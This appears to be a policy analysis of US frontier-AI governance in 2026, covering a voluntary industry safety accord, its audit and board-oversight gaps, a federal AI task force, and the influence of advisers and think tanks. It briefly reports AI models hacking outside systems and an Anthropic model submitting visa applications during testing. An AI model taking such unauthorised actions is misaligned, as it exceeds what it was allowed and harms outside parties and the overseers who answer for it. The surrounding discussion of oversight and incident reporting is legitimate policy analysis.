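The four layers closely resemble how American public companies control their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. Companies had most of these layers before Enron collapsed in 2001, but the layers did not prevent Enron's fraud, partly because its audit firm, Arthur Andersen, earned more from the company in 2000 for other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to register and inspect audit firms, limited the other services they could sell to the companies they audit, and introduced prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The accord has no equivalent of any of these measures.

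Its omissions matter in different ways:

- Penalties: a company that breaks the accord owes nothing and loses nothing under its terms. Trump called it "morally binding".
- An enforcer: the text names nobody to receive complaints or decide whether a company has complied.
- A standard for auditors: nothing defines who is qualified, what "independent" means, how much access the auditor gets or what counts as passing.
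- Publication: the stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence, but the auditor reports to a board committee, and the company need not release the findings.

The signatories also did not promise to delay a model. If an auditor finds that the controls do not work, the company should fix them, but it can keep training or selling the model in the meantime.

Technology auditors were the first to notice the missing standard. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, called it a giant loophole in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) and asked who would audit the auditors. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest in strict standards, which would favour established firms like theirs, but they are right about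 the incentive. Without a common standard, a company can pick the auditor least likely to cause trouble, and the public could not tell a demanding audit from a lenient one.

The accord has no enforcer of its own, but federal and state officials could still act against some broken promises. The FTC has long treated breaking a public promise as deception, and in 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook in a privacy case. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor would be taking a legal risk. A case about "robust" internal controls would be much harder to win because the signatories never defined the word. State attorneys general have similar powers over deceptive practices and do not need the president's approval to use them.

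Supporters think the accord's looseness is useful. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the latitude needed for innovation, including in safety. His argument is fair for the technical controls, because nobody yet knows the best way to monitor a frontier model and a detailed rule could soon be out of date. But it is a poor reason to leave out publication or a test of auditors' independence, because neither depends on the state of the technology.

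Trump argued that the companies have enough at stake to behave well. They do stand to lose customers and face lawsuits if a model causes a disaster. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that the race among developers drives unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on other people, and he called for legal liability and regulation. His objection gained support on the day of the signing when, as Basu recounted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An active board committee might have taken such warnings more seriously, but OpenAI's board had set up a safety and security committee in 2024, so having a committee is clearly not enough.

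### The promises of 2023

Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all except xAI, had already joined a similar set of voluntary commitments under President Biden. The White House announced the first of these in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

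| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts help look for dangerous behaviour in models | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
| Publication | Public reports on the abilities, limits and risks of significant new models | None required |
| Protection of model weights | A specific promise | No specific promise |
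| Board oversight | None specified | An independent committee |
| Duration | Until regulation covers substantially the same issues | No end date |
| Penalties | None | None |

The 2023 commitments were broader, as they also included research on bias and privacy, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. The accord covers how a company is run in more detail and, unlike the 2023 commitments, requires an outside check on the company itself as well as on its models. But it drops the promise of public reports, which is a step backwards because outsiders relied on them to judge whether companies had kept their commitments.

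*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to answer that question. It scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

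These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what companies did. A company may guard its weights well without disclosing it, sometimes for good security reasons. Including some later signatories that were not frontier developers also lowers the average. Even so, the results are a warning for the accord, because its first two steps take place entirely inside the company, where outsiders are least able to check them.

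*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), a more informal review by MIT Technology Review, reached a similar conclusion. The magazine asked the first seven companies what they had done and found better testing and more watermarking of AI-generated content, but no meaningful gain in transparency or accountability. Because the companies were describing their own work, the finding about accountability is more convincing than the finding about testing.

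Voluntary promises change what companies do mainly when the promised action is specific and visible. By that measure, the accord's best clause is the commitment to hire an external auditor, because it is easy to tell whether a company has done so.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said on September 29 that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the defence secretary and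 Sacks as members. Commerce, which houses CAISI and sent the June letter to Anthropic, is not among the departments named in the main press accounts.

The task force has a broad mandate to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI while protecting the public, and to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It also has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibility for them, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

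The report is due on February 1, 2027, if the period began with Trump's announcement. But Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, dated the start to October 15, when the members formally adopted their charter, which would give them until February 12. Either way, the report will reach a Congress that Democrats control.

According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while being tested. In response, the task force told AI companies, before its first official meeting, to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the industry. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

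This language was tougher than anything in the accord, but its legal force is doubtful. No statute gives the task force power to demand reports from companies or punish them. However, its members run agencies that do have such powers, and the developers had seen in June the effect of one letter from a cabinet secretary. A company would therefore probably comply even if its lawyers thought it had no legal duty to.

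At the October 15 meeting, the members commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. Its subjects are how to control AI models and assign responsibility for them, how to protect computer networks and essential infrastructure, and how to handle biological risks and technology with both civilian and military uses. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Among the leaders, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the accord, and Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

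Such a system would partly fill the August framework's gap on incidents, but reporting to the government would still leave the public uninformed. Michael is also an awkward choice to receive the reports. Anthropic is still in court over the designation that rested on his memo, and it has reason to worry that an honest report of a failure could become evidence against it. Companies would be more willing to report problems early to a neutral recipient such as CAISI.

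### What the companies had done by December

The accord had no dates for two months. On December 3, the task force met with the six companies to set them. Clayton's vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took part. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

By December 31, 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
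- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By January 31, 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) appears to have publicly named an auditor under the accord by December 6. The visible result so far is a shared set of deadlines. The dates suggest that at least some of the companies had not finished the basic steps. Others may have had less to do, since the Associated Press noted in September that the companies already took some of these measures in some form or had already promised them. OpenAI's board committee is one example. A company can meet the deadline by relabeling an existing team or committee without becoming any safer, so the useful evidence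 will be whether these bodies do anything new.

The order of the deadlines is odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor who arrives early could help improve the standards, but would then be judging their own advice. The board committees may meet on or before the day the standards are due, when they will have little compliance to review. The audits also have no completion deadline.

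The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* softens some of the accord's wording. In the statement, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet, whereas the accord commits them to having the committee. The statement also describes the auditor's job as monitoring model safety, which is less specific than the accord's task of assessing whether the company's controls work. Reporters who treat this as a change of policy may be reading too much into a brief statement, but a company that wanted a vaguer audit could quote it.

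Setting dates was still an improvement on promising "robust" controls, which nobody could check, because anyone can check in January whether a company has announced a roadmap and hired an auditor. The companies could make that check far more informative by publishing the auditor's name, fee and terms of access.

### What Trump said, and what changed

Trump's public position on AI risk moved several times in the autumn of 2026.

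- On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported.
- On September 29 he signed the accord, compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Earlier that day he had vowed not to "stifle" the technology.
- On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force.
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
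- On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Only the events of September 29 and October 4 changed policy. The first produced company promises and new official terms, and the second created a body to follow up on the promises. The "hoax" remark did not stop the government's testing programme, and no White House order or bill is known to have followed the remark about guardrails. The December 3 deadlines set dates for steps the companies had accepted two months earlier.

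The November statements are compatible if "guardrails" means controls that companies adopt voluntarily, since Trump can accept those and still oppose regulation. The accord fits both remarks. The main shift in his position came between September 14 and October 4, when he went from dismissing the most serious fears to appointing his intelligence chief to study the risks. It is unclear what persuaded him. The hacking incidents, public opposition to data centres and calls from AI executives to slow down came at about the same time, and an accord with the industry let him respond to all three without a new law.

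Trump's speeches are therefore a poor guide for developers to what the government will do, and orders, letters and deadlines are better evidence. The administration sent its June letter to Anthropic ten days after it had disclaimed licensing.

### Coordination under and after Susie Wiles

When Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, he told it to report to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The agencies involved needed someone to settle their disputes. Clayton cannot give orders to the Pentagon or the FTC, and his vice chairs have their own departments to run. The June testing order also splits work among several agencies, so it needs someone to settle disputes too. In both cases, Wiles was the official below the president best placed to make the agencies agree.

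Wiles has since left the White House, in one of several departures. The Information described the result in the headline *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy After Staff Upheavals*. Sacks had already given up his post as AI czar, though he still advises Trump. Clayton's temporary move into Cairncross's old job would leave him responsible for both halves of the working group on the accord.

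Concentrating the work in one person could speed up decisions. Clayton can settle a question about the accord without waiting for another office, and the task force still got six rival companies to agree on dates at the December meeting. But he also leads the intelligence agencies, which will limit the time he can give to board committees and audit standards. Since the accord has no dedicated staff or budget and no basis in statute, its follow-up depends heavily on whether he stays in his job and remains interested. Kratsios could take over some of the coordination at OSTP, which already does such work, but OSTP has no authority over the intelligence agencies that lead the testing.

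## Advisers who move between government, think tanks and AI companies

By the time Jay Clayton took charge of the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, most of the people who had designed Trump's AI policy had left. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the AI Action Plan, works for OpenAI. David Sacks, the former AI czar, advises Trump from outside the White House, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser, left to start a policy institution. Only Michael Kratsios still has his White House job. All four have ties to technology companies or industry-friendly think tanks, and critics argue that the industry has captured federal AI policy.

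### How to tell whether an adviser had influence

An adviser influences a policy if it would have turned out differently without them. Nobody can rerun the decision, so the evidence is indirect.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a text | Whose ideas and wording reached the page | Who set limits on the draft, or whether anyone acted on it |
| Access at the moment of decision | That the adviser had a chance to change the outcome | That the president was not already leaning that way |
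| Appointment power | Whose allies do the daily work | That the allies do what their patron wants |
| Later employment | Whom a company finds useful | That the adviser favoured the company while in office |

Access is usually the strongest evidence of influence, because a decision that changes hours after a phone call is hard to attribute to coincidence. A later job is weak evidence of what someone did in government, unless they began discussing it while still there. It is more useful for judging what they say after taking the job.

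### Dean Ball's route to OpenAI

Ball began writing about AI at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, according to his own *Biography*. He had previously managed a programme on state and local government at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He joined OSTP, the White House science office, in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on August 11, less than three weeks after the administration published the Action Plan, MeriTalk reported. He returned to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank where he had briefly been a fellow.

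Accounts of Ball's part in the plan differ slightly. He calls himself its "primary staff drafter". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) credits him with "a key role", while the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog that scrutinises executive branch appointments, calls him the primary author. Ball's own description is probably the most accurate, because "staff" implies that he worked under more senior officials. Trump had assigned the plan to three senior advisers almost three months before Ball arrived. The watchdog also calls Ball the main architect of two July 2025 executive orders, one to speed up permits for data centres and one to promote exports of American AI.

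Ball had less control over the plan than these titles suggest. In June 2026 he said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that the plan contained fairly little on AI governance, which he had worked on before and after his time in government. He blamed a "tough Overton window within the admin at the time", meaning a narrow range of ideas that colleagues would accept, and the fact that the plan could not propose new laws. The plan also leaves out one of his own earlier proposals. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, written before he joined OSTP, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses.

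Ball also had little control over what happened next. He guessed that agencies had finished 30 to 40 percent of the plan after 11 months, counting classified work. The Wilson Center's later count, which relied on public records, was lower. He said career officials and junior appointees had followed the plan well, but cabinet secretaries were not looking to it for guidance as they reacted to Claude Mythos Preview. The June export controls on Anthropic's models worked against the export programme he had helped to design. Foreign officials had told him they feared that Americans would switch off the models in a dispute, and he had spent months assuring them that this would not happen.

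On July 6, 2026, Ball became head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, a small new team that works on legislative proposals and the company's internal governance. He reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI has a separate department for lobbying. Ball remains a non-resident fellow at FAI. Its leaders, Graves and Bodach (2026), described the move as "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit" in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*.

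Ball said he had reached the limit of what he could learn about AI companies from outside. He wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that OpenAI would have no right to approve or edit his writing, except on matters such as lawsuits and confidential product plans. Kwon seemed comfortable with that, and told Axios that "we won't always agree on everything" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*).

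Ball joined OpenAI almost 11 months after he left the White House. In June 2026 he said the company had approached him "a little while ago", and there is no public evidence of talks while he was in government. The job is therefore weak evidence that he wrote the Action Plan to benefit OpenAI. It is a stronger reason to read his current work with care, since an employee may avoid a subject even if no one edits his work.

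### How Ball's views changed

Ball opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for harm. A year later he supported its milder successor, SB 53, because new "reasoning" models had impressed him. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent and called AI-assisted bioweapons "a real threat model, obviously". He still opposed ambitious regulation. Speaking of AI's shape and economics, he said "you can't govern the technology until you have a better sense of that".

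He argued that early rules are hard to remove, so a government that guesses wrong may be stuck with laws for the wrong problem. It might prepare for rogue AI, for instance, when the greater danger was a few companies becoming too powerful. He preferred measures that would be useful in almost any future, such as transparency rules, whistleblower protections and screening of DNA orders. He also thought that "the risks that government is best positioned to address are these catastrophic ones". A supporter of early regulation could reply that waiting also risks lock-in, because companies that grow rich and powerful without rules can better resist them later.

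Ball criticised the order on voluntary testing when Trump signed it. By June 2026, after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, he was arguing in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that the order had created "a de facto licensing regime". He called for "a technocratic law, passed by Congress and not by Executive fiat", that would restrain the government as well as the companies. He pointed out that when the FDA rejects a drug, it has to explain its reasons in writing and the company can appeal, whereas Anthropic had no such protection.

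But Ball did not want an FDA for AI. Drawing on the work of legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, he proposed that elected politicians decide what is fair and how much catastrophic risk the public should accept, while competing private bodies, under public supervision, answer technical questions such as how serious a jailbreak is. He thought officials had handled the Fable case badly because they had to make a technical judgment quickly, had little background and held a grudge against the company.

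His objection to government testing is mainly about secrecy and control. In the Cognitive Revolution interview he praised the NSA's skill in cybersecurity, but warned that "government monopolization of frontier AI is potentially how we get very scary outcomes". He feared that agencies would test models the public has never heard of against standards nobody can see. He also noted that most proposed rules apply when a company releases a model, while some of the most important decisions will concern models that companies use internally. Voluntary testing shortly before release would come too late for those decisions.

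Ball expects AI self-improvement to be gradual, but he argued that even a 10 percent chance of a sudden jump would justify making plans now. He likes the idea of a letter from the FTC promising not to treat narrow cooperation between companies on safety as a cartel, although he is sceptical of a coordinated pause.

Since joining OpenAI he has written mostly about power. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), the first post on his team's blog, he called the concentration of power the most serious long-run risk from AI. He accepted that a "small but serious category of risks" requires collective action, but said it should be "as narrow and modest as possible". In October he told an audience at Harvard to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans in running society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball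 Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

The biggest change in his position, from waiting to asking for a federal law, came before he started at OpenAI, though probably after the company had approached him. More capable models and the Fable episode explain the change at least as well as the new job does. He was already worried about powerful companies in 2025, when he told Wiblin that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us", and he wrote in his first post for the company that no single firm should control the economy. His independence will face a harder test when he disagrees with a particular OpenAI decision.

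### David Sacks and his investments

Sacks is a venture capitalist who helped Trump raise money from the technology industry, including by hosting an event at his San Francisco home in June 2024. He was close to JD Vance, according to Fortune (2024). Trump named him AI and crypto czar in December 2024. He served as a special government employee, a part-time status that let him keep his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

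Federal criminal law bars officials, including part-time ones, from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House can waive the ban if it decides that an official's interest is too small to affect their work. It gave Sacks waivers for both cryptocurrency and AI in 2025. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of investments related to digital assets. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules.

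A waiver makes an official's work legal but doesn't remove the financial incentive. Sacks's holdings were so broad that he stood to gain from almost any policy that made AI companies more valuable. He also seems to sincerely dislike regulation, so it is hard to tell which of his positions came from conviction and which from self-interest. A case in which his investments conflicted with his stated beliefs would be better evidence of his motives.

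Sacks left his post as czar in late March 2026. The Daily Signal reported that he had used up the 130 days a special government employee may serve. A White House adviser had initially said Sacks would keep his duties, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Sacks now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) with Kratsios. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen. Fortune (2026) noted that Trump left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

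Sacks's public statements about Mythos changed within weeks. According to *Leviathan Waking*, he first suggested that Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem with its safety warnings. He later said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and praised OpenAI for making it widely available to people defending their systems. Together, the two statements fit a preference for wide release better than a consistent judgment about the danger.

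In September he told a Politico event that developers should be responsible for the safety of their products, according to a CNBC story, *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the accord on self-policing opened with much the same principle. This suggests he may have influenced the accord, but the companies and Trump had their own reasons to like the principle.

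### The calls before May 21

The best evidence of industry influence comes from the week in May 2026 when Trump was due to sign the order on testing frontier models. The White House shared a draft with companies late on Tuesday, May 19, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) also reported efforts to get Vance's staff to object. Trump cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

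Sacks had left his White House post almost two months earlier, so his access did not depend on it. Semafor reported that the callers' arguments also appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

But the calls may only have reinforced what Trump already thought. A source told Axios that the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation", and that Sacks "hated it" too. The source was anonymous and dismissed the order as something "doomers wanted", so this account may be biased towards the order's opponents. A technology industry source objected on more practical grounds, questioning why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding security flaws and whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments.

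Twelve days later Trump signed a similar order with a shorter review period, and the Treasury kept its role. The callers therefore delayed the programme and perhaps shortened the review, but they did not stop it.

The industry was also divided. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the May draft and that the White House had cleared the company to seek AI regulation in the states. Only five months earlier, Trump had ordered his administration to fight state AI laws.

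### Krishnan, Kratsios and the new adviser

Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. According to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026), he helped write the Action Plan and arrange the May 2026 testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. He planned to leave at the end of June and start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy. His record only partly fits the capture argument, because he helped the government gain access to test frontier models.

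After the departures, an aide who had worked with Krishnan and Sacks carried on their work, including the push to preempt state laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The remaining officials were divided. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Axios reported that the action against Anthropic had worsened the dispute.

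Kratsios is the best example of appointment power. He worked for the investor Peter Thiel, served as the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, and was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, before taking over OSTP. He is also a former FAI board member, and the Revolving Door Project says he brought Ball into government. The project lists four other people with FAI ties in federal jobs, including a senior adviser at CAISI.

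Kratsios's own views are close to the administration's. He has rejected international attempts to govern AI centrally, and Trump's December 2025 order told him and Sacks to recommend a law preempting state AI rules. When Ball left OSTP, Kratsios wrote that he was fortunate to have Ball "outside of government to help turn the President's vision into reality", as MeriTalk reported. Ball later attacked some of the administration's most important decisions on AI, and said he "would have totally resigned" over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic if he had still been there.

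On September 19, 2026, Trump promised to appoint a new AI czar and create an "AI force", without naming anyone. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton as czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Unlike Sacks and Krishnan, he did not come from a firm that invests in AI.

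Gold (2026) saw the September announcement as an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad publicity in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*. That may well have been the motive, since Trump promised in the same post not to "hinder or stifle" AI companies. But the task force under Clayton has demanded reports of rogue behaviour and set deadlines for outside auditors, which is more than a publicity exercise would require.

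### Has the industry captured AI policy?

Capture means that officials who should serve the public come to serve the industry they oversee. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) makes this charge against Sacks, who it says "has been steering Trump's AI policy to the benefit of industry". The argument depends on four premises:

1. People with industry ties held the jobs that shaped policy.
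2. They stood to gain from the result.
3. They changed what the government did.
4. The policies favoured the industry at the public's expense.

Sacks and Krishnan came to government from venture capital, and Kratsios came from an AI company. Ball came from think tanks, but the Revolving Door Project links FAI to Thiel and Musk. A common defense of hiring from the industry is that few people understand frontier AI and many of them work there. Ball described the government's new system as the work of about 20 people, "15 of whom don't have a ton of context for AI". Rinehart (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also complained of newcomers with little technical background. Scarce expertise is a good reason to hire people from the industry but a weaker reason to let them keep their investments, because the government can ask them to sell their holdings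 or stay out of certain decisions.

Sacks had an obvious financial interest in the outcome, but the evidence about Ball is thinner. The Revolving Door Project notes that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, that it opposed SB 1047, and that Ball shares its support for federal preemption. But Ball opposed SB 1047 two years before OpenAI hired him, which suggests that the company chose someone who already agreed with it on some points. Hiring friendly experts can still tilt a debate by giving them more money and attention than their opponents. Critics rarely mention that Ball has also advised groups that promote or carry out independent evaluations of AI, and that these groups could benefit from the private auditing he favours.

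The advisers' effect on policy is harder to establish. The May calls probably delayed an order, and Ball's drafting put his ideas into the Action Plan. But Trump disliked regulation anyway, and the biggest change of 2026 went against what Sacks wanted. Mythos, one company's product, changed federal policy more than any adviser did. Rinehart thinks it caused the 2026 change by pushing the administration from a "staunchly pro-innovation stance" towards "an ad hoc licensing regime".

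These advisers also disagree with one another. Sacks opposed the May order, OpenAI supported it, and Ball criticised the June version for its secrecy. Ball wants a federal law but thinks supporters of preemption are attacking the wrong state laws, because those on frontier safety are similar to one another and often have the industry's support. These disagreements are evidence against a single industry agenda that the advisers all carried out, but they do not disprove capture, because rival companies could each have friends in different offices.

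The premise that policy favoured the industry is the weakest. Developers have benefited from the repeal of Biden's reporting duties, and from a testing programme and an accord without penalties. But companies also lost several important fights:

- Congress refused in 2025 to block state AI laws, and the states went on to regulate frontier developers.
- The Pentagon moved to drop Claude, although the NSA and other agencies continued working with Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).
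- The Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes' notice, by Ball's account, before imposing export controls that took its best models offline. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".
- OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved.

Anthropic suffered most of these losses, but there is no public evidence that its better-connected rivals asked for the export controls, and the limits on GPT-5.6 show that a company on good terms with the White House could face restrictions too. A critic could still argue that those rivals have captured the government, and favouritism of that kind would be a serious problem. Ball thought politics had influenced the response to Fable, along with a genuine security concern and a lack of expertise, but he could not say in what proportions.

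The evidence supports a claim of industry influence over federal AI policy, but not of regulatory capture. A few investors and executives could reach the president at the last minute, and at least one adviser shaped AI policy while holding hundreds of technology investments. Their access won them delays and lighter terms, but it did not reliably protect AI companies once officials saw a security threat or considered a company an opponent.

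## Conservative think tanks and the disagreement on the right

Some of the ideas that investors and executives were arguing about began in papers by right-leaning think tanks, and other think tanks on the right helped to defeat them. Nearly all of these think tanks want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether states should be allowed to regulate it and how far conservatives should trust large technology companies.

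### What a think tank does

A think tank is a research organisation that tries to influence policy. Its staff may draft model bills, testify to Congress or take jobs in government. They can also make a position respectable within a party, which is harder to measure. For example, a Republican who wants to block state AI laws has an easier time if a scholar has already supplied a precedent and an argument about start-ups.

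Lobbyists work for clients who want a particular result, and federal law requires most professional lobbyists to register. Most think tanks are charities, and tax law limits how much they may lobby. But the limit does not cover testimony that a committee requests in writing, or nonpartisan analysis that a charity shares widely, so a think tank can try quite hard to influence Congress without doing anything that tax law counts as lobbying.

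Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group, both signed a letter organized by Americans for Prosperity. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) urged Congress to adopt temporary federal preemption.

A think tank paper represents its authors' views more than their employer's. The Heritage Foundation, for decades the best-known conservative think tank in Washington, prints a notice on its reports that they do not necessarily reflect its views. "Heritage's position" is therefore shorthand for what its staff publish, and it can change with staff turnover.

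### The limited-government case

Free-market institutes think that government should usually wait for evidence of harm before regulating a technology. Adam Thierer made this argument in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), which he wrote at the Mercatus Center before moving to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer 2025), a submission to a House working group, credits the success of the American internet industry to a Congress that did not try to solve every hypothetical problem in advance.

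For harms that do occur, Thierer would rely on product recalls, ordinary lawsuits, and laws against deception and discrimination. He quoted Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), who had written that "the best AI law may be one that already exists".

Thierer bases his case against the states on the number of AI bills. Legislators introduced more than 900 in the first three months of 2025, he wrote, compared with 743 in all of 2024, and start-ups lack the money to comply with dozens of regimes. Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), which promotes marriage and family life, looked at state regulation and found no dire "patchwork" of the kind the administration describes (Hayden, in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*). Both may be right, since most bills never become law and companies have to obey only those that do. However, an investor planning five years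 ahead would reasonably worry about proposed laws too.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a similar position but leaves states more room to act. In March 2026 one of its scholars backed the White House's legislative framework because training and deploying models crosses state lines. He was content for states to keep applying their general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection to AI companies. After the midterms, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) described an opportunity for a light-touch law, because any bill from the new Democratic majorities will have to survive Trump's veto.

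These institutes disagree about what to give up for preemption. By June 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a trade in which technology companies would get some preemption in return for supporting several online child-safety bills. In R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow told the companies to refuse. One of the bills, the Kids Online Safety Act, would make platforms responsible for preventing harms as vague as "anxiety" among minors. Thierer and Withrow argued that this would let the government decide which speech is harmful. They also expected the trade to produce "Swiss cheese" preemption that would leave most state rules in place.

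The Cato scholar doubted that any age check could protect users' privacy. Chilson was more willing to bargain, telling The Daily Signal in April that the art of the deal was "finding out how everybody can claim to have won something".

Some of these institutes extend their suspicion of government to the Trump administration. Cato's scholar saw "an apparent hypocrisy" in the White House framework, which asks Congress to stop federal agencies from coercing AI companies over ideology. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the think tank closest to Trump, took the Pentagon's side in that dispute. The dispute helps distinguish institutes that merely follow the industry, which would have defended Anthropic, from those that merely follow the president.

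### The national security case

Other conservatives start from the danger that AI poses when enemies use it or when nobody controls it. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the technology think tank where Dean Ball is a fellow, wants Congress to preempt state laws but also to give the federal government more responsibility. FAI's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) argues that the federal government is best placed to handle threats from autonomous hacking and biology, but only if Congress funds technical experts at bodies such as CAISI.

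Despite its title, the article lists serious gaps in the White House framework, which it says has no transparency or safety-testing requirements for frontier developers and no protection for whistleblowers. It urges Congress to set national disclosure requirements "sooner rather than later". It also calls the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic the worst recent example of "jawboning", or informal government pressure.

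AFPI's AI policy director, Yusuf Mahmood, said in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) that he wanted enough transparency to prevent a "fully unaccountable reign by big tech elites", but not so much regulation that America loses to China. Few conservatives would object to that. The difficulty is deciding which rules would slow AI development enough to matter, and a duty to disclose test results probably wouldn't slow it much.

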